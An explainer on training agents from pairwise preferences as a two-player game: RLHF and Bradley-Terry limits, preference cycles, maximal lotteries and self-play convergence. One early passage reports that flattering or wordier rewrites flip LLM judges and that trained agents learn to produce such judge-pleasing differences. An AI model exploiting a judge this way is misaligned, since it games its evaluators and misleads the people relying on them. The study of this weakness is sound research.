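# Training agents on pairwise preferences with self-play and two-player game methods

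## Pairwise comparisons as the payoffs of a game

In training on pairwise preferences, a machine-learning system, or agent, learns from judgements about which of two outputs is better. An output may be an answer to a question, a plan, or a stretch of movement by a robot. The judge may be a person, a language model prompted to compare answers, or a preference model, which is a learned function that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. These judgements replace the reward function that a designer would otherwise have to write by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot, for which nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward.

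Most developers turn the comparisons into scores and train the agent to score highly. The alternative is to treat each comparison as a game. Two players each submit an output, the judge picks the winner, and the agent learns to play well. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay from his AI control blog, reproduced on Arbital. He suggested that developers could handle preferences with "the same techniques we use to play two player games with large state spaces".

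### Why compare instead of rating

Christiano's argument starts from the difficulty of rating an agent's action with a number between 0 and 1. The right number depends on what the agent is capable of and what else it could have done, and the rater may know neither. The ratings also have to be sensitive, because the agent has no reason to make a small improvement if it gets the same number either way. And they have to be consistent, because small improvements are lost in the noise if the rater's use of the scale drifts from day to day. Consistency is harder to maintain on a finer scale. Comparing two outputs avoids the problem, since the rater needs no scale and the second output supplies the context.

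Christiano also considered having the evaluator list every action open to the agent and grade accordingly, but no real evaluator has enough time for that. Alternatively, a critic could answer each action with a counterproposal, and the evaluator could grade the action by comparing the two. He regarded direct comparison as a cleaner version of the critic scheme, because one learning system can play both sides and neither side has to move second.

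Experiments with human raters support him, with one qualification. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. Some participants gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities, and others said which of two quantities was larger. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. Direct comparison took less time and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks, including estimating city distances (17% against 46%) and rating advertising taglines (29% against 31%). However, one comparison yields at most one bit of information, while a rating can take a hundred values, so comparisons give the better final estimate only when their noise is low enough to make up for this.

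Language models that act as judges show the sensitivity problem clearly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers. When the model scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when it saw both answers together. Where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison was 78.5% accurate. *PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can tell good from bad use of a user's history, found a similar pattern with five judges and 403 pairs. Separate scores put the better answer ahead in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, while direct comparison was right 89.0% of the time.

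However, the greater sensitivity of direct comparison can also make a judge easier to mislead. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting answers that a judge had ranked second to make them sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewrite reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, against 9% when the judge scored answers separately. On pairs built to follow their instructions equally well, direct comparison produced a tie at most 7.3% of the time, while separate scoring did so at least 84.6% of the time. The judges were open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, now some way behind the frontier, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models. But the same problem could plausibly affect any judge, because placing two outputs side by side makes small differences visible whether or not they matter.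 An agent trained on the verdicts will learn to produce the differences the judge prefers, even when they don't improve the output.

### The game, its equilibrium and exploitability

The comparison function C(a, b) takes two outputs and returns a number from -1 to 1, positive when the judge prefers a. If P is the probability that the judge prefers a to b, then C = 2P - 1, so a 60% preference is a payoff of 0.2 and an even split is 0. The function has to be antisymmetric, meaning C(a, b) = -C(b, a). Real judges often violate this, for instance by favouring whichever answer comes first. Asking the judge in both orders and using (C(a, b) - C(b, a)) / 2 makes the payoff antisymmetric.

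A policy is the agent's probability distribution over outputs, given a prompt or situation. When one player draws outputs from a policy π and the other from a policy π′, the expected payoff to the first is

C(π, π′) = Σ π(a) π′(b) C(a, b),

summed over all pairs of outputs. The second player receives the negative of this, which makes the game zero-sum, and both players choose from the same outputs under the same rules, which makes it symmetric. This is the preference game. Each prompt defines its own copy, because the policy is free to behave differently on each.

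An equilibrium policy is one that no other policy beats more than half the time, meaning that C(π, b) ≥ 0 for every output b. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many outputs. Any policy has an expected payoff of zero against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee more than zero. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then implies that some policy guarantees exactly zero. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) made this policy the target of language-model training and called it a Nash equilibrium, the standard term in game theory. In other fields, including social choice theory, it is called the minimax winner, the von Neumann winner or the maximal lottery. Christiano claimed that gradient ascent and evolutionary search on comparisons would reach it "if they converge", which is an important condition.

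Exploitability measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is the largest expected payoff any opponent can obtain against the policy, and it is zero exactly when the policy is an equilibrium policy. Computing it requires checking only opponents that always submit the same output, because the payoff of an opponent that mixes outputs is an average of the payoffs of those outputs and cannot exceed the largest of them.

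A policy can be optimal by an ordinary measure and still be highly exploitable. In *Dueling algorithms*, Immorlica, Kalai and colleagues (2011) describe two search engines that rank the same n pages, with the user choosing the engine that places the wanted page higher. If all pages are equally popular, the wanted page has the same average position under every ordering, so every ordering is optimal for an engine with no competitor. But a rival can copy the engine's ordering and move the top page to the bottom, which places every other page one step higher. With ten pages, the rival wins 90% of the time, an exploitability of 0.8.

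Ordinary reward maximisation is a special case of the preference game, in which the comparison function is a difference of values. Suppose that every output a has a value V(a) between 0 and 1 and that C(a, b) = V(a) - V(b). The expected payoff of π against π′ is then the average value of π minus the average value of π′. The opponent's policy only subtracts a constant, so the best reply to any opponent is to maximise V, and the equilibrium policies are exactly those that play only outputs of the highest value. A policy's exploitability is the gap between the highest value and the policy's average value.

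### Standard RLHF

The usual way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues trace its modern form to two groups who independently proposed learning from preferences instead of numerical rewards in 2011. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, applied the idea to deep learning by having people compare short segments of an agent's behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps for language models. The developer trains a model to follow instructions, collects comparisons and fits a reward model to them, then optimises the language model against that reward model. The reward model is a learned function that gives each single output a score r(a). *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) writes out the objective for the last step, which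 is to maximise the average score minus α times the KL divergence from a reference policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reference policy is usually the model before preference training, and a larger α keeps the new policy closer to it. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

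Fitting scores to comparisons requires an assumption about how the two relate, usually the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. In this model, the probability of preferring a to b is σ(r(a) - r(b)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(-t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for a gives about 73%. Fitting picks the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

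Standard RLHF therefore follows Christiano's advice when collecting data, but then converts the comparisons back into ratings. If the Bradley-Terry assumption is true, this conversion loses little. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, in this case and with enough data, the fitted model reproduces the true preference probabilities for the pairs that were compared. The output with the top score then wins at least half of its comparisons against every other output, so always choosing it is also an equilibrium policy.

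Even here, maximizing the average score and maximizing wins can favor different policies when the agent cannot always choose the best output. Munos and colleagues give an example with three outputs scored 0, 1 and 10. A policy that chooses the output scored 10 a fifth of the time and the one scored 0 otherwise has an average score of 2, but it loses about 58% of its comparisons against a policy that always chooses the one scored 1. A rare, very large lead raises the average score much more than it raises the number of wins.

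The larger difficulty is that scores impose an order. If r(a) exceeds r(b) and r(b) exceeds r(c), then r(a) exceeds r(c), so a reward model cannot represent a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives this as the reason for replacing the reward model with one that takes both outputs at once. We can work out by hand what a reward model does with a cycle, and we discuss the evidence on how often real preferences form cycles later.

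### Three outputs in a cycle

If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time, the payoffs are C(A, B) = 0.2, C(B, C) = 0.6 and C(C, A) = 0.4.

| Output submitted | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the mixture (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | -0.4 | 0 |
| B | -0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | -0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium policy plays A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. Against this policy, A's expected payoff is 0.2 × 1/3 - 0.4 × 1/6 = 0, B's is -0.2 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0, and C's is 0.4 × 1/2 - 0.6 × 1/3 = 0. No opponent can therefore gain against it, and no other policy in this game has that property. In any cycle of three, each output's equilibrium share is proportional to the size of the payoff between the other two. A has the largest share because the payoff between B and C is the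 largest.

If we fit a Bradley-Terry model to the same preferences, with every pair compared equally often, each output's predicted number of wins at the best fit equals its actual number. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 + 30 = 90 times, B wins 40 + 80 = 120 times and C wins 20 + 70 = 90 times. A and C must therefore have the same score, and B must have a 60% predicted chance of beating each of them, so its score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The fitted model thus predicts that B beats A 60% of the time, although B actually beats A only 40% of the time.

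An agent that maximises this reward always plays B, and an opponent that always plays A beats it 60% of the time. Its exploitability is 0.2, compared with 0.4 for always playing A and 0.6 for always playing C. Only a policy that mixes outputs can reach zero. The KL penalty produces a mixture, but not in the equilibrium proportions. If the reference policy gives the three outputs equal probability, the penalised policy plays A and C equally often because their scores are equal, while the equilibrium policy plays A three times as often as C.

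The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer collected. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the assumption fails, the fit minimises the average KL divergence between true and fitted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In the example, A overtakes B to rank first once the data contain more than two and a half times as many comparisons of A with B as of each of the other pairs. The reward-maximising agent then plays only A and loses to C 70% of the time, even though the judge's preferences have not changed. The equilibrium of the true preferences does not change either, but finding it with a learned preference model still requires enough data on every pair.

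Small changes in the mix of judges can have the same effect. Munos and colleagues imagine a crowd of three types of people choosing among X, Y and Z, each with one firm preference and otherwise indifferent. The first type prefers Y to X, the second X to Z and the third Z to Y, so the crowd's preferences form a cycle although no individual's do. If the first type is slightly rarer than the other two, a reward model ranks X highest and the agent plays only X. If that type is slightly more common, the agent plays only Y. The equilibrium policy plays each option about a third of the time and shifts gradually as the mix changes.

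### Outputs too many to list

Anyone can solve the game by hand if there are three outputs, and a computer can solve it by linear programming if there are a few thousand. A language model has far too many possible outputs to list in a payoff table. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and with 50,000 possible tokens there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. Christiano's phrase "large state spaces" refers to this problem, since every partly written output is a state in which the agent has to decide how to continue. The policy consists of all those decisions together.

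Even a very large game can sometimes be solved. The ranking contest between search engines has n! possible orderings, but Immorlica and colleagues could still compute equilibrium strategies for it because its payoffs have a compact mathematical form. They also showed that for games of this form, a procedure for finding approximately best replies is enough to build an approximate equilibrium when combined with learning algorithms that keep regret low (regret is how much better the best fixed choice in hindsight would have done). However, they cite a proof that zero-sum games with compactly described payoffs are intractable in general, and nobody has found a convenient form for a human reader's taste in essays. The remaining option is to sample outputs, have the judge compare them and adjust the policy.

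The best-known successes at large two-player games came in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. In the preference game, neither player sees the other's output while writing. That makes it closer to imperfect-information games such as poker, where players hide their cards, and Stratego, a board game in which they hide the ranks of their pieces. It is simpler than either in one respect, because no cards are dealt, there are no bets to interpret, and the opponent's finished text arrives too late to react to.

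In the three-output example, the first player can break even by playing a mixture only because the second player cannot see which output it chose. A second player who could see the choice would answer A with C, B with A and C with B. The first player could then do no better than to play B and lose 60% of the time.

It also undermines tree search, which Go programs use to look ahead from a position, evaluate the positions they reach and choose a move based on the results. Suppose that B and C begin with the same word and A with a different one. A program that examined only the branch in which both players had written the shared word would find that B beats C 80% of the time, and would discard C. But the equilibrium policy includes C. Without it, the agent would settle on A, which beats B but loses to C 70% of the time. The value of a half-written output depends on how often the opponent writes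 A, and searching below that point in the tree cannot determine this. Search methods for poker handle this problem by tracking a probability for each hand the opponent might hold. The equivalent here would be to track a probability for each text the opponent might be writing.

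## What the equilibrium selects and whether it is a sensible target

The equilibrium policy is worth computing only if it is a good policy for an agent to follow. Judges who disagree about outputs are like voters who disagree about candidates, and voting theorists studied much the same question decades before machine-learning researchers did.

Kreweras described the equilibrium policy in 1965. Peter Fishburn analysed it in 1984 as the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over candidates that does at least as well as any other when voters compare a draw from each. Dudík and colleagues named it the von Neumann winner in 2015, in work on learning only from pairwise comparisons. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) traces this history and makes the policy a target for reinforcement learning.

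In the voting version, the payoff of a against b is the number of voters who prefer a minus the number who prefer b. Dividing this by the number of voters gives C(a, b). *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy Munos and colleagues aim for is the maximal lottery if people who are indifferent between two outputs choose at random.

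With finitely many outputs, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium for any preferences. Swamy and colleagues use Sion's more general 1958 theorem and assume that any mixture of two available policies is also available. Neural networks of a fixed size may not satisfy this assumption, in which case the equilibrium can be a mixture of several networks that no single one reproduces.

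There can be more than one equilibrium, but according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), this happens only in degenerate cases such as exact ties.

### When one output beats all the others

An output that wins more than half of its comparisons against every other output is called a Condorcet winner. If there is one, call it a*, the equilibrium policy always plays it. If a policy π sometimes plays something else, an opponent who always plays a* breaks even when π plays a* and has a positive expected payoff the rest of the time. This makes π exploitable, so it can't be the equilibrium policy.

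Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove the converse in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. If preferences have no ties and no output beats all the others, every equilibrium policy randomizes over at least three outputs.

Standard RLHF can miss a Condorcet winner even when the preferences contain no cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But across all pairs, red gets seven votes in total (five against green and two against blue), blue gets six and green gets two. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs by this total, which voting theorists call the Borda count, so the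 reward-maximising agent answers red.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this in a small experiment with Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and 2,048 synthetic comparisons. The model trained with RLHF answered red almost every time, while the one trained with Swamy and colleagues' self-play method answered blue. When they removed green from the data, the RLHF model switched to blue as well. The experiment allowed only three one-word answers, so it confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about how either method handles longer text.

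### When no output does

Even without a Condorcet winner, there is a smallest group of outputs, called the Smith set, whose members each beat everything outside the group. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium policy never plays anything outside the Smith set. This is because any policy that sometimes does can be beaten. An opponent can play only the policy's outputs that are in the Smith set, in the same proportions. It then breaks even against those outputs and wins on average against the rest. If the policy plays nothing from the Smith set, any member of the set beats it.

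The equilibrium policy may leave out some members of the Smith set. Liu and colleagues give an example with four outputs in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, the third beats the fourth and the fourth beats the first, each with two-thirds of the votes. All four are therefore in the Smith set. The second also beats the fourth, and the third beats the first, by the same margin. An equal mixture of the first three outputs then beats the fourth 5/9 of the time, and this mixture is the only equilibrium policy. When cycles are common, the Smith set can contain every output, in which case requiring membership excludes nothing.

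These properties depend very little on the size of the payoffs. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the preference probability P with a payoff Ψ(P), where Ψ can be any function. They prove that, if Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the equilibrium stays inside the Smith set exactly when two conditions hold:

- Ψ(P) < Ψ(1/2) whenever P < 1/2, so that losing a majority comparison is worse than a tie;
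- Ψ(P) + Ψ(1 - P) = 2Ψ(1/2), so that the game is symmetric up to a constant.

The payoffs C = 2P - 1 and ln(P/(1 - P)) both meet the two conditions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the second payoff is the difference between the two outputs' scores, so the game becomes ordinary reward maximisation when that model is correct and keeps the Smith property when it isn't. Shi and colleagues show separately that a payoff of 1 for any majority and -1 for any minority also works. The choice of payoff affects how often the policy plays each output. With this last payoff, the equilibrium for the earlier three-output cycle plays each output with probability 1/3, instead of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

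The symmetry condition requires the probabilities of preferring a to b and b to a to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee this, so training on them may favour outputs outside the Smith set. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders of presentation fixes this.

### Merged populations and near-copies

Suppose two groups of judges have different preferences but share an equilibrium policy π. In each group, C(π, b) ≥ 0 for every output b. The payoff in the combined population is a weighted average of the two groups' payoffs, so it is also at least zero, and π is still an equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues note that this is useful to developers who reuse preference datasets. The result doesn't cover the harder case, in which the groups have different equilibria.

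Adding up votes passes this test too, because the totals of two groups can be added together. But it fails when some outputs are near-copies of others. In the colour example, green is a worse version of red. Everyone prefers red to green, and both lose to blue by three votes to two. Adding green gives red five more votes and blue only three, which puts red ahead. Similarly, a developer who fills a dataset with slightly worse paraphrases of one answer can raise that answer's reward without anyone liking it more.

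The equilibrium doesn't have this weakness. If we replace an output with several versions that all do equally well against everything else, the versions can share the original's probability and the other outputs keep theirs. Swamy and colleagues credit Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2016) with proving that maximal lotteries combine such consistency properties, including the one for merged populations. Rules that always choose a single winner cannot satisfy all of them, according to the same proof.

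Maura-Rivero and colleagues also describe maximal lotteries as independent of irrelevant alternatives "in a probabilistic sense". Whether this is true depends on which outputs count as irrelevant. Removing an output that the equilibrium policy never plays leaves the policy in equilibrium, and so does adding one that cannot beat the policy. But adding an output that does beat it can change the relative probabilities of the existing outputs. If A and B are the only options in the three-output example, the equilibrium policy always plays A. Once C is available, it plays B a third of the time, even though preferences between A and B have not changed.

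### Can another output reliably do better?

Christiano defended the equilibrium by claiming that if the policy ever plays an output x, no alternative y reliably outperforms x, because for every y there is some plausible output z against which x does better than y does.

This is nearly true. Let p* be an equilibrium policy, and let its support be the outputs it plays with positive probability. No output gains against p*, so C(y, p*) ≤ 0 for every y. The average of C(x, p*), with x drawn from p* itself, is C(p*, p*) = 0. Numbers that are all zero or less can average zero only if each of them is zero, so C(x, p*) = 0 for every x in the support. Subtracting gives

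Σ p*(z) [C(x, z) - C(y, z)] = C(x, p*) - C(y, p*) ≥ 0,

summed over the outputs z in the support. Either at least one term is positive, so x does better than y against something the policy really plays, or every term is zero.

The exception is the second possibility, where x and y do equally well against everything in the support. This is harmless if y is an exact copy of x, but y can also be better than x. Suppose x and y tie with each other, and x beats a third output 60% of the time while y beats it 90% of the time. Always playing x is an equilibrium, since nothing beats x, yet y never does worse than x and sometimes does better. Any such y must tie exactly with x in a direct comparison, because x is in the support, so Christiano's claim holds in full if there are no exact ties.

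He also wrote that x does better than y on average against the policy's own outputs. The proof shows only that x does at least as well as y, since all outputs in the support have the same average, zero.

Many policies that are far from equilibrium also have this property. In the three-output example, always playing C has it, because C does better than either alternative against some output, but that policy's exploitability is 0.6. So the argument shows that the equilibrium contains no plainly inferior outputs, but it is not a reason to play the rest in the equilibrium proportions.

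This guarantee also applies only to an exact equilibrium, which training won't reach. Consider a policy that plays a Condorcet winner 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces gibberish that loses every comparison. The most any opponent can gain is 0.001, so the policy looks almost perfect by exploitability even though one answer in a thousand is gibberish. Low exploitability only limits how bad the policy is on average, so a developer who cares about rare failures has to look for them in some other way.

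### Representing a divided population

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of human preferences better than a reward maximiser does, and their crowd of three types allows an exact check. Let type 1 (Y over X) make up 1/3 - ε of the crowd, and let type 2 (X over Z) and type 3 (Z over Y) make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. Indifferent people contribute nothing to the payoff, so

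C(Y, X) = 1/3 - ε, C(X, Z) = 1/3 + ε/2, C(Z, Y) = 1/3 + ε/2.

These payoffs already add up to 1, so each output's equilibrium probability equals the payoff between the other two, which is 1/3 + ε/2 for each of X and Y, and 1/3 - ε for Z.

If each option is compared once with each of the other two, the expected number of wins is 1 + 3ε/4 for X, 1 - 3ε/4 for Y and 1 for Z, so the reward maximiser switches from X to Y as ε falls below zero.

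| ε | Share of type 1 | Equilibrium policy (X, Y, Z) | Reward maximiser | Its worst comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 23.3% | 38.3%, 38.3%, 23.3% | always X | loses to Y 61.7% of the time |
| 0.01 | 32.3% | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% | always X | loses to Y 66.2% of the time |
| -0.01 | 34.3% | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% | always Y | loses to Z 66.4% of the time |
| -0.10 | 43.3% | 28.3%, 28.3%, 43.3% | always Y | loses to Z 64.2% of the time |

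A change of two percentage points in the share of type 1 reverses the reward maximiser's behaviour but barely affects the equilibrium. If the developer estimates the shares from a sample of people, the equilibrium is the safer choice here.

However, the equilibrium does not give each type what it wants in proportion to its numbers. The probability of Z equals the share of type 1, whose only firm preference is for Y over X. If type 1 grows to 60% of the crowd and the others shrink to 20% each, the policy plays Z 60% of the time and Y only 20%. This happens because a larger type 1 makes Y stronger against X, and Z beats Y. The mixture protects the policy from being beaten, and it resembles fair representation at ε = 0 only because the types happen to have equal shares.

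The equilibrium policy also does not always respond smoothly to changes in preferences. With two options, it jumps from one to the other as soon as the majority changes sides, just as the reward maximiser does. Swamy and colleagues object that, when a population is split evenly between two options, a tiny estimation error in a reward model makes the agent always choose one and leaves half the people dissatisfied. The same error in a preference model has the same effect on the equilibrium.

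A policy can mix and still ignore a minority, although Liu and colleagues regard mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. Suppose that 60% of people rank D last and split evenly into three groups whose rankings of A, B and C form a cycle. The other 40% rank D first and are evenly split on how to order A, B and C. A, B and C each beat D by 60% to 40%, so they form the Smith set, and the equilibrium policy plays each a third of the time and never plays D. The variety in its answers comes entirely from disagreements within the majority.

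### Lost strength of preference

A win-or-lose comparison records which output a person prefers but not by how much. If three people slightly prefer one answer and two find it offensive, that answer still wins. Christiano thought the equilibrium was acceptable for the applications he had in mind, even if C only takes the values 1 and -1.

Binary verdicts lose less information than they seem to. If each verdict is 1 or -1 and judges disagree, the average over many verdicts is 2P - 1, where P is the probability that a judge prefers the first response, so the payoff still distinguishes a 90% preference from a 55% one. The average does not show how strongly each person prefers a response. Standard RLHF, trained on the same verdicts, cannot recover that strength either and can only treat agreement between people as if it were strength of preference.

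A developer could ask for graded verdicts instead, as Christiano's definition of C allows. If the three people give their preferred answer an advantage of 0.2 and the two give theirs 0.9, the average payoff is (3 × 0.2 - 2 × 0.9)/5 = -0.24, and the offensive answer loses. But this works only if 0.9 means the same to everyone, which brings back the problem of consistent scales that comparisons were meant to avoid. Graded verdicts also give people a reason to exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer.

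A more general reply is that no method can do much better with the same information. Economists measure the lost welfare by distortion, which compares the total welfare a rule achieves with the maximum possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* bounds the worst-case distortion of maximal lotteries when only anonymous pairwise comparisons are available, and describes a sense in which they are optimal by this measure. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so another rule may do better on the preferences people actually have. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the aim as a policy that no other policy dominates in comparisons, without reference to a hidden utility. On that view there is no total welfare to maximize, though the two offended people might still want their welfare counted.

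### Answers that vary by chance

When the equilibrium policy mixes, two people who ask the same question can get different answers purely by chance. This matters much more for medical advice than for a poem. The guarantee also holds only before an output is drawn. In the three-output example, if the policy produces C, 80% of judges would have preferred B.

The defence is that in a cycle any fixed answer has this problem, since some other answer beats it. Swamy and colleagues add that mixing avoids dissatisfying the same part of the population every time, although the example with D shows that this sometimes fails. If consistency is more important, the developer can draw one answer from the policy and keep it. If there are no ties, Christiano's argument still shows that no alternative is reliably better than that answer. The developer loses protection against an opponent who knows the chosen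 answer, but a deployed assistant usually has no such opponent.

### Bare majorities

The opposite complaint applies when there is a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers, one of which beats the others 53%, 52% and 51% of the time. The equilibrium policy always gives that answer, even though almost half the judges prefer the alternative in each comparison. The KL penalty used in practice reduces this effect by keeping the policy near the reference policy, but the reference policy need not reflect what the minority wants.

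Margins this small are also hard to measure. Estimating a preference of 51% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 independent comparisons of the same pair. Shi and colleagues show that a learned preference model is enough to find the Condorcet winner if it gets the direction of every majority right, but this is hard when preferences are close to 50%.

Xiao and colleagues proposed preference matching as an alternative in 2024. For preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model, the policy produces each output a with probability proportional to exp(r(a)), where r(a) is the output's score. If one of two outputs is preferred 51% of the time, the policy produces it 51% of the time and the other 49%.

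Shi and colleagues asked whether a different payoff could make the target policy the equilibrium. Bradley-Terry preferences without ties always have a Condorcet winner, so a payoff that always selects the Condorcet winner cannot do this. They also proved, for payoffs that do not always select it, that none makes the target policy the unique equilibrium for every possible target. The theorem assumes that comparing an output with itself always gives the same constant, and that the payoff between two different outputs is a smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, which is all that a Bradley-Terry comparison reveals.

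The result also assumes that the payoff cannot vary with the number of outputs n. If it can, a payoff of -p(b)/p(a) between different outputs and n - 1 between identical ones makes the target policy p an equilibrium. But for a language model, n is extremely large and unknown. Xiao and colleagues instead achieved matching by modifying the RLHF objective, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes a method that aims for proportionality to the population.

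Proportionality also has a drawback. If 90% of judges prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, a preference-matching policy gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, while the equilibrium policy never does. Liu and colleagues are most concerned about policies that give a single answer to prompts asking for an opinion, and the case for matching is much better there. But we can't tell from the comparisons which kind of prompt produced them, because a 51% majority can occur when people want different things or when they want the same thing and can't tell which answer provides it.

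## Training one learner against itself

Christiano's essay on Arbital gives a rule for adjusting a policy from sampled comparisons. The agent draws two outputs, a and a′, independently from its current policy. The developer then follows the gradient of the expected value of C(a, a′) with respect to the first argument only, which treats a′ as the output of a fixed opponent even though the same policy produced both.

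### Why only the first argument

Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of the policy π. The expected payoff of the policy against itself, C(π, π), is zero whatever θ is, because C is antisymmetric. A quantity that is always zero has a derivative of zero. By the chain rule this derivative is the sum of two parts, one for each argument:

∂₁C(π, π) + ∂₂C(π, π) = 0.

Any change that improves the policy as the first player improves it equally as the opponent, so the two effects cancel. Differentiating through both players' outputs therefore gives updates that average zero and contain only sampling noise. To learn how to beat the current policy, the learner should be differentiated only through the first player's output.

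If the policy is a table of probabilities, the partial derivative with respect to the probability of an output y is

u(y) = C(y, π) = Σ π(b) C(y, b),

which is y's expected payoff against the current policy. In the earlier three-output example, a policy that plays A, B and C equally gives payoffs of -0.067 for A, 0.133 for B and -0.067 for C. The gradient moves probability towards B.

When there are too many outputs to list, the developer can estimate the gradient from samples as C(a, a′) ∇log π(a). This raises the probability of a if it won the comparison and lowers it if it lost. The same comparison gives a second estimate, -C(a, a′) ∇log π(a′). Reinforcement learning usually subtracts an estimate of the average reward to reduce noise, but here the average is already zero. If C is a difference of values, V(a) - V(a′), the rule reduces to ordinary gradient ascent on V.

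The update that theorists analyse most is multiplicative weights, or Hedge. It multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of its payoff:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η u_t(y)) / Z_t, with Z_t = Σ π_t(y) exp(η u_t(y)),

where η is the step size, u_t(y) is y's payoff against π_t, and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to 1. Swamy and colleagues note that a common reinforcement-learning method, the natural policy gradient, is equivalent to this kind of update for some ways of writing the policy, and that the popular algorithm PPO approximates it.

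Christiano's claim that training reaches the equilibrium if it converges is correct for multiplicative weights. Suppose every output starts with positive probability and the policies converge to a policy π. An output can keep a positive share only if its growth factor, exp(ηu(y))/Z, tends to 1, so all outputs that keep a positive share have the same payoff against π. The average of those payoffs is C(π, π) = 0, so each of them is zero and Z tends to 1. If an output whose share tends to zero had a positive payoff, its growth factor would eventually stay above 1 and its share would grow, a contradiction. So no output has a positive payoff against π, and π is an equilibrium policy. This argument leaves open whether the policies converge.

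### One learner in place of two

The traditional way to solve a zero-sum game by learning is to run two learners against each other. Freund and Schapire showed in the 1990s that if both have low regret, their average policies approach an equilibrium. But for large neural networks, this requires keeping two models in memory, and training them against each other is known to be unstable.

Swamy and colleagues proved that the preference game needs only one learner, and called the method Self-Play Preference Optimization, or SPO. Suppose two copies of the same learning algorithm start from the same policy. The first copy's payoff for an output y is C(y, π), where π is the second copy's policy. The second copy's payoff for y is -C(π, y), which equals C(y, π) by antisymmetry. Both copies therefore receive the same payoffs and make the same update, so by induction they stay identical in every round.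 A single learner playing against its own current policy produces the same sequence of policies. The argument also holds for a randomized algorithm if both copies use the same random numbers.

The guarantee for the average policy takes only a few more lines. After T rounds with policies π_1, ..., π_T, the learner's regret against the best fixed output b is

Reg(T) = max_b Σ C(b, π_t) - Σ C(π_t, π_t).

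Every term in the second sum is zero. The first sum is T times C(b, π̄), where π̄ is the equal mixture of all T policies. Hence

exploitability of π̄ = max_b C(b, π̄) = Reg(T)/T.

In self-play, low regret and low exploitability of the average are thus the same thing. Swamy and colleagues' theorem has 2Reg(T)/T because they measure distance from equilibrium as the sum of what each player could gain by deviating, and the two gains are equal in a symmetric game. The average approaches equilibrium under any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T.

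For multiplicative weights we can bound the regret directly from the update. Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives

ln π_{T+1}(y) - ln π_1(y) = η Σ u_t(y) - Σ ln Z_t.

If the learner starts with n equally likely outputs, the left side is at most ln n, since no probability can exceed 1. Payoffs lie between -1 and 1 and average zero under π_t, so ln Z_t is at most η²/2 by Hoeffding's lemma. Rearranging shows that no output's total payoff exceeds (ln n)/η + ηT/2, so the exploitability of π̄ is at most (ln n)/(ηT) + η/2. This bound is smallest when the step size η is √(2 ln n / T), and the bound then also equals √(2 ln n / T). With three outputs, guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.01 takes about 22,000 rounds at a step size of 0.01.

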